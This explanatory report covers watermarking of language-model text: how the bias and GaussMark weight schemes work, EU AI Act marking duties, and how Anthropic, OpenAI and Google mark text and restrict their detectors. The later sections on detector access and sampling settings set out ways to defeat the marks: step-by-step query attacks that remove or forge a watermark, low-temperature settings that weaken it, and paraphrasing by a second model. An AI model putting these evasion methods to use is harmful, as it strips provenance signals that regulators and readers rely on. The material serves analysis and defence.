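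In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues add a small random number to each token's bias, a constant in the network's last layer that the model adds to the token's logit. The random numbers are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the list of them is the key. The effect resembles Unigram, except that each token gets its own boost or penalty. At σ = 0.5, a typical boost multiplies a token's odds by about 1.6. To test a text, the detector adds up the key's numbers for all the different tokens in it. Unmarked text should score about zero, because its positive and negative numbers tend to cancel out.

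Christ and colleagues proved that removing the mark requires a much larger change to the biases than adding it did. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, or several dozen for a vocabulary of 50,000. An attacker who doesn't know the original biases can only guess which way to move them, and a large change in the wrong direction ruins the model.

The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess at the original biases is the marked biases, with normally distributed uncertainty around them. For detection from text, it also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases. Any such proof must limit what the attacker knows, since someone who knew enough about good text could train a new model.

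In tests on OPT-1.3B with responses of about 300 tokens, the detector caught at least 80% of marked texts when σ was 0.5 or higher. The researchers then attacked the larger OPT-6.7B by adding more random noise to the biases. When the added noise was the same size as the mark, the detector still caught more than 80% of texts when σ was 0.6 or higher. When the added noise was twice as large and σ was 1, a language model rated the text's quality at zero out of 100, and the detector still caught at least half the texts.

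The proof is less useful for short texts with a weak mark. At σ = 0.3, it gives no meaningful result for responses with fewer than about 125 different tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

### GaussMark

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add noise to the weights of a single layer inside the network. The noise, ξ, is the key. A small change to the weights θ alters the log-probability of a text $y$ by approximately

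$$\ln p_{\theta+\xi}(y) - \ln p_\theta(y) \approx \xi \cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)$$

The gradient $g$ shows how each weight would have to move to make the text more likely. If ξ happens to point in a similar direction, the marked model writes that text more often. The detector therefore measures how well the two line up:

$$\psi = \frac{\xi \cdot g}{\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

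where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the writer had no access to the marked model, ψ follows a standard normal distribution over all possible keys, whatever the text contains. A score above 2.33 therefore has a 1% false positive rate. Repeated phrases, which cause false alarms with token watermarks, don't affect this guarantee. One key can still treat many similar texts alike, so false alarms may come in clusters.

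Adding GaussMark's noise doesn't slow generation, but detection requires the model itself, because the detector must compute the gradient. The formal test also uses the prompt, which somebody checking an essay rarely has. Block and colleagues report almost no loss of quality and some robustness to edits and to translation into another language and back. GaussMark was somewhat harder to detect and less robust than a green list, but it affected quality much less.

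### What ordinary users do to a mark in the weights

People who download a model often modify it for reasons unrelated to its watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists four common changes that a durable watermark should survive: quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning (setting some weights to zero), merging (combining several models into one), and fine-tuning (training further on new data).

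*OpenStamp* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened all four watermarks it compared: GaussMark, the bias mark, a green list trained into the weights, and the paper's own design, which remained the most detectable. The result doesn't contradict the proof that the bias mark is hard to remove, because fine-tuning can change more than the biases, and the web text provides information about natural writing that the proof assumes an attacker lacks.

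A watermark may also weaken more in some kinds of text than in others. *OpenStamp* cites earlier evidence that after a model is trained to follow instructions, its watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, the kind of text most people use a chatbot for.

Merging can also weaken a mark, because it mixes marked weights with unmarked ones. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a training method that accounts for this. At the same model performance, its mark lasted significantly longer than one from the standard method, including when the researchers merged several fine-tuned models over several rounds.

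Even a mark that survived all four changes would cover only the models released with it. A developer can't recall an unmarked model that people have already downloaded, so anyone who wants unmarked text can keep using it and accept the quality of an older model.

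## Putting a text watermark into service

Despite these limits, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. According to the law firm William Fry, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

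### What the law covers

The Act requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define these terms. A reliable method distinguishes a system's output from other content in normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. The definitions set no minimum detection rate, and providers don't have to use experimental technology. A watermark that fails after a thorough paraphrase can therefore comply, at least until something clearly better is ready for use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

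The Commission exempts standard editing and changes that leave the meaning of a person's text largely intact. It also places source code and its comments outside the rule. Claude's watermark depends on how many words the model chooses, so it doesn't follow these boundaries.

| Text | Does the law require a mark? | Claude's watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an article | Yes | Present |
| Translation | No | Present throughout |
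| Grammar correction | No | Often too faint to detect |
| Source code | No | Sparse, for example in comments |

If a journalist writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation is fully marked, even though the law would have allowed Anthropic to leave it unmarked. The guidelines don't forbid this extra marking, but it means a positive result can't show that a text is one the EU wanted people to be able to identify as artificial.

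### The Code of Practice

The Act lets providers choose the method. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives more detailed guidance. Six independent experts led the drafting, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July, the law firm Reed Smith reports.

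Companies that sign can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply. Those that use other methods have to prove to different national authorities that these are adequate, and the European Commission says the authorities will assess them individually. As of 18 November, the Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

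According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final Code, most content needs at least two layers of marking. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, needs only one because it can't carry metadata. Providers have to watermark such text only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

The exemption for short text will rarely change what a provider does. The software must choose the first token before the reply's length is known, so it will usually mark short replies too. Detection is also still unreliable at 200 tokens, since OpenAI's detector misses about a fifth of passages of that length even on a favourable subject.

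The provider must also offer a detector, normally for free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations must have free access without volume limits. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, adds that the detector must not keep the text people submit.

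By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn. Freshfields lists four ways to do this:

- A standard interface can send each query to the right detector.
- A publicly readable "signpost" in the content can indicate which detector to use.
- A group of signatories can run a shared detector.
- A provider can use another method that works comparably well.

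Each of the first three options has a drawback for text. If a standard interface doesn't identify which provider's mark to look for, it may have to query every provider's detector, and each detector would then need a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. A signpost avoids the extra tests, but anyone who can read it can probably also find a way to remove or copy it. A single leak from a shared detector that holds every company's key could expose all the keys.

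### When a business relies on its supplier's mark

A company that sells a chatbot under its own name is a provider, so Article 50(2) applies to it even if the model belongs to Google or OpenAI. A company that only uses someone else's chatbot to write its brochures is a deployer, and the marking duty falls on the chatbot's provider.

Under point 74 of the guidelines, a provider may rely on a mark added by its model supplier if the mark complies with the Act, but the provider remains responsible for demonstrating compliance. The same applies to detection. The Commission states that a mark is not enough without a means of detecting it.

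A business therefore needs to know whether its supplier watermarks the output of the exact model the business uses, whether any settings interfere with the mark, and who can test for it. If the supplier can't answer, the business can run an open model and add its own watermark during sampling, or mark the finished text, which the guidelines also allow. PostMark works on finished text, but it made GPT-4's responses about two thirds longer, which few businesses would accept.

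### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark text

The three companies have made different choices about where the mark appears and who controls it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain | SynthID-Text |
| Where it applies | Supported models worldwide, including through cloud partners | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; the API worldwide if the customer opts in | The Gemini app and website, and the API according to Google staff |
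| Customer's control | No switch described | On or off in the API | No setting in API requests |
| Who can test text | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations | No public tool |

Anthropic's approach is the simplest for customers because they don't have to turn the watermark on. It covers Claude's apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, as well as Claude models offered through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic lists 19 models with text watermarks, several of them released before the law took effect. A business that builds on one of these models can't turn the watermark off for customers outside Europe.

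OpenAI leaves more to its customers. Rijo reports that OpenAI announced its watermark on 5 October for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users on all plans in the EU, to be rolled out over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn it on for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI says this lets them "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". A European start-up that uses the API without knowing it has such obligations will therefore produce unmarked text.

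OpenAI's regional limit also leaves a gap, because someone in the United States can use ChatGPT to write an unmarked article for European readers. Under the Commission's guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use of a system's output in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the rules. But that passage concerns systems that are not on the EU market, and ChatGPT is. It therefore seems legally unsettled whether marking output only for users in the EU is enough.

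### Is text from the Gemini API marked?

Google's answer to this question changed within a single discussion on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The developer of a small European game wanted to rely on Google's mark under point 74. Google's documentation mentioned text watermarking only for the Gemini app and website. The developer had also found no provenance metadata in a live API response, but that check can't reveal a watermark in the words.

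A Google employee first replied that text from the API carried no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. After checking with colleagues, the employee corrected this and said that Google does watermark API text, including text from Google AI Studio and Antigravity, two of its development tools.

The correction is the best evidence available and suggests that the answer is yes, but it is weak support for a compliance file. Other developers asked about particular models, Google's Vertex AI service, structured output and when the marking had begun. Google later replied that it applies SynthID to several kinds of content but doesn't publish activation dates for each model. It referred developers to a documentation site and added that forum replies are not legal advice.

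The same reply confirmed that no public tool can check text from the Gemini API. Google's SynthID Detector portal accepts only images, video and audio, and its published detector code works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google is developing text support for another detection service but gave no release date. One developer in the discussion provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain. If Google's mark is present, that developer may have met the part of the duty that covers marking, but cannot offer customers a way to check for the mark.

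### Why OpenAI held back a watermark in 2024

In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but had held it back for about a year. OpenAI responded that the method was accurate but easy to defeat by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. The newspaper described an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not.

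The technical problem remains, since changing a quarter of the words reduces textGrain's detection rate to 17%. But the law has changed, and OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to an October update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

The law also makes it harder for users in the EU to avoid the watermark by switching to another large provider. Outside the EU, OpenAI still doesn't watermark ChatGPT's output, while Claude now carries a watermark by default, so ChatGPT is the rival without one, the reverse of the positions in OpenAI's survey. Restricting the detector also partly addresses the worry about stigma, because a suspicious teacher can't simply paste in a student's essay.

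### Who may use the detector

According to Rijo, OpenAI cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping its text detector off the public web. Its detectors for images and audio are public. Anthropic offers everyone a free tool that reads the signed metadata in files but limits its text detector to a private preview. It accepts applications from regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and universities, and civil society groups in the EU, and from some businesses that need to check their own output.

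The Code seems to permit this. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese law firm, says that access to less reliable methods, such as detecting watermarks in free-form text, will be restricted to specialists. But the Commission's guidelines require the means of detection to be available to "the persons potentially exposed to the content". Someone who receives a suspicious letter is such a person, but can't test it for any of the three companies' watermarks.

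False accusations are a good reason for caution, but a provider could reduce them by setting a stricter threshold and explaining the result more clearly. Attacks on the watermark are harder to prevent once a detector is public, because an attacker can use it to check whether their edits have removed the mark.

If the green list is fixed and the false positive rate is 1%, an attacker can remove the watermark from the earlier 200-token example by reducing the number of green tokens from 130 to 116. Without a detector, the attacker has to replace about 90 tokens at random to bring the average count down that far. With a detector that returns an exact score, the attacker can replace one token at a time, query the detector, and undo any change that doesn't lower the score. If half of the replacement words are green, this takes about 45 queries and leaves only 14 tokens changed.

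An attacker can also use the same method in reverse, to make a detector attribute human text to the provider. In a 200-token human text, about 100 tokens are green by chance, so the attacker needs 17 useful changes to reach the threshold, which takes about 75 queries. A wider context makes the effect of each change less predictable but doesn't prevent the search.

A detector that returns only a yes or no reveals less to an attacker than one that returns a score, though the attacker can still learn something from texts close to the threshold. It is also less useful to honest users, who can't see how strong the evidence is. A reasonable compromise would give vetted organisations the full score and the public only a yes or no, with a strict threshold and a low limit on queries.

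The privacy rules make such attacks harder to spot. A provider that deletes every submission can't tell when one account sends a series of nearly identical texts, which would otherwise be an obvious warning sign. It can still count queries, which is another reason to vet the organisations that receive unlimited access.

### Why the key stays secret

Someone who has the key can remove or forge the mark without access to a detector. If the key leaks, the provider has to replace it, and any later match with the old key is weak evidence because anyone who has it could have produced the match.

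Publishing the method is much less dangerous than revealing the key. Google has released the code for SynthID-Text, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, but neither release includes the company's own key. Publication lets outside researchers test the design, as many have done with SynthID-Text, but it also shows attackers what to look for, so the watermark's security should depend only on the key.

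If the key is secret, only the provider can test for its watermark, so it could deny having produced an embarrassing text and nobody could check. Anyone who wants a text tested also has to show it to the provider, which is awkward for a lawyer with a confidential document or a journalist with a leaked one. Work on verifiable detection, such as VOW (2026), aims to reduce the need to trust the provider's answer.

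Cryptographers have a standard tool that could address both problems, the verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function. The provider has a secret key $k$ and publishes $g^k$, where $g$ is a public element of a suitable mathematical group. Computing $k$ from $g^k$ is infeasible. To test a text, the tester and the provider would do the following:

1. The tester converts each context in the text into a group element $x$, picks a random number $b$, and sends $x^b$ to the provider. The random number hides the context.
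2. The provider returns $x^{bk}$, with a proof that it used the same $k$ as in the published $g^k$.
3. The tester removes $b$ by taking the $b$-th root, which leaves $x^k$, and computes the watermark's keyed numbers from that.
4. The tester adds up the score without showing the text to the provider.

The provider can't secretly switch keys for an inconvenient text. But the tester learns which words the key favours in those contexts, so anyone with unlimited access could eventually learn enough to forge the watermark. The provider must build its watermark on this function from the start. The proof shows only that the provider used its published key for the test, not that the model used that key when it wrote the text. A tester can check whether the model uses the published key by generating some text with the model and testing it.

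### Settings that weaken the mark

A customer can unintentionally weaken a watermark by lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, the choice in the weather example becomes 92% "grey" and 8% "overcast", and its entropy falls from 1.03 bits to 0.39. If the length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the entropy, as in Aaronson's guarantee, a text made up of such choices has to be about seven times as long. With greedy decoding, the watermark disappears because the software makes no random choices.

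Businesses often set a low temperature for tasks such as customer support, where they want consistent answers. A company that relies on its supplier's watermark should therefore test text generated with its own settings, not the defaults.

Anthropic's warning about changing the temperature, top-p or top-k covers six models: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 and 3, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5, and Haiku 4.5. Its documentation doesn't explain why the warning leaves out newer models. Customers may not be able to change these settings on those models, or Anthropic may apply the watermark at a different point in sampling.

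For a business in the EU, the safe course is to keep the default settings on those six models or move to a newer one. The warning also gives anyone who wants unmarked text from Claude an easy method to try, at least until Anthropic retires the older models.

### Privacy

The European rules leave little room for giving each customer a different key to trace who generated a text. The Commission says providers should not process information about a text's creator for marking and detection, and should delete any other personal data as soon as detection is complete.

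Anthropic says nobody could use the watermark or its key to recover information about a user, an organisation or a conversation. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal prompts or conversations either. Users have to trust the companies because they can't examine the keys.

Logging would be much more intrusive. It is an optional supplement under the Code, and PLMJ notes that it suits text better than fingerprinting does. For a chatbot that people consult about their health or marriages, better detection of paraphrases hardly seems to justify keeping a permanent record of every response.

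### What users and publishers object to

When users asked whether watermarking would make Claude slower or more expensive, Anthropic said that the effect on speed is negligible and that the price stays the same because the watermark adds no tokens. The measurements for SynthID-Text support the claim about speed, and InfoQ (2026) also reports no change in API prices. Anthropic also says that the watermark doesn't change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

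Programmers worry that a changed word could break their code. Anthropic replies that the watermark mostly affects arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. This is right when the model is certain. When the model is unsure and one of its options is wrong, a distortion-free watermark still picks the wrong one as often as ordinary sampling would, so the claim that "it will have a negligible effect on the actual code" is about averages. Since the law doesn't require marks in source code, a company with worried customers could leave code unmarked.

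Anthropic is less convincing in its reply to people who think the watermark is pointless. The company concedes that rewriting every word removes the watermark, but argues that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That may be fair when a person does the rewriting. But when another model paraphrases the text, AI wrote both versions, and the new one may carry no watermark.

The visible label and the invisible mark follow different rules. Under Article 50(4), a publisher must disclose that text is AI-generated if the text informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Freshfields explains that, under the Code, the publisher must name the responsible person and document how it organises reviews, but need not record the review of each article.

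A newspaper can therefore ask Claude for a first draft, have an editor check it, and lawfully publish it without a label. The published text may still contain the watermark, and a rival newspaper or a fact-checker with access to the detector could find it. Readers might take the watermark as proof that the paper had hidden something it had to disclose. Because the watermark can't show whether an editor reviewed the article, the newspaper's best defence is its own record of how it handles AI drafts.
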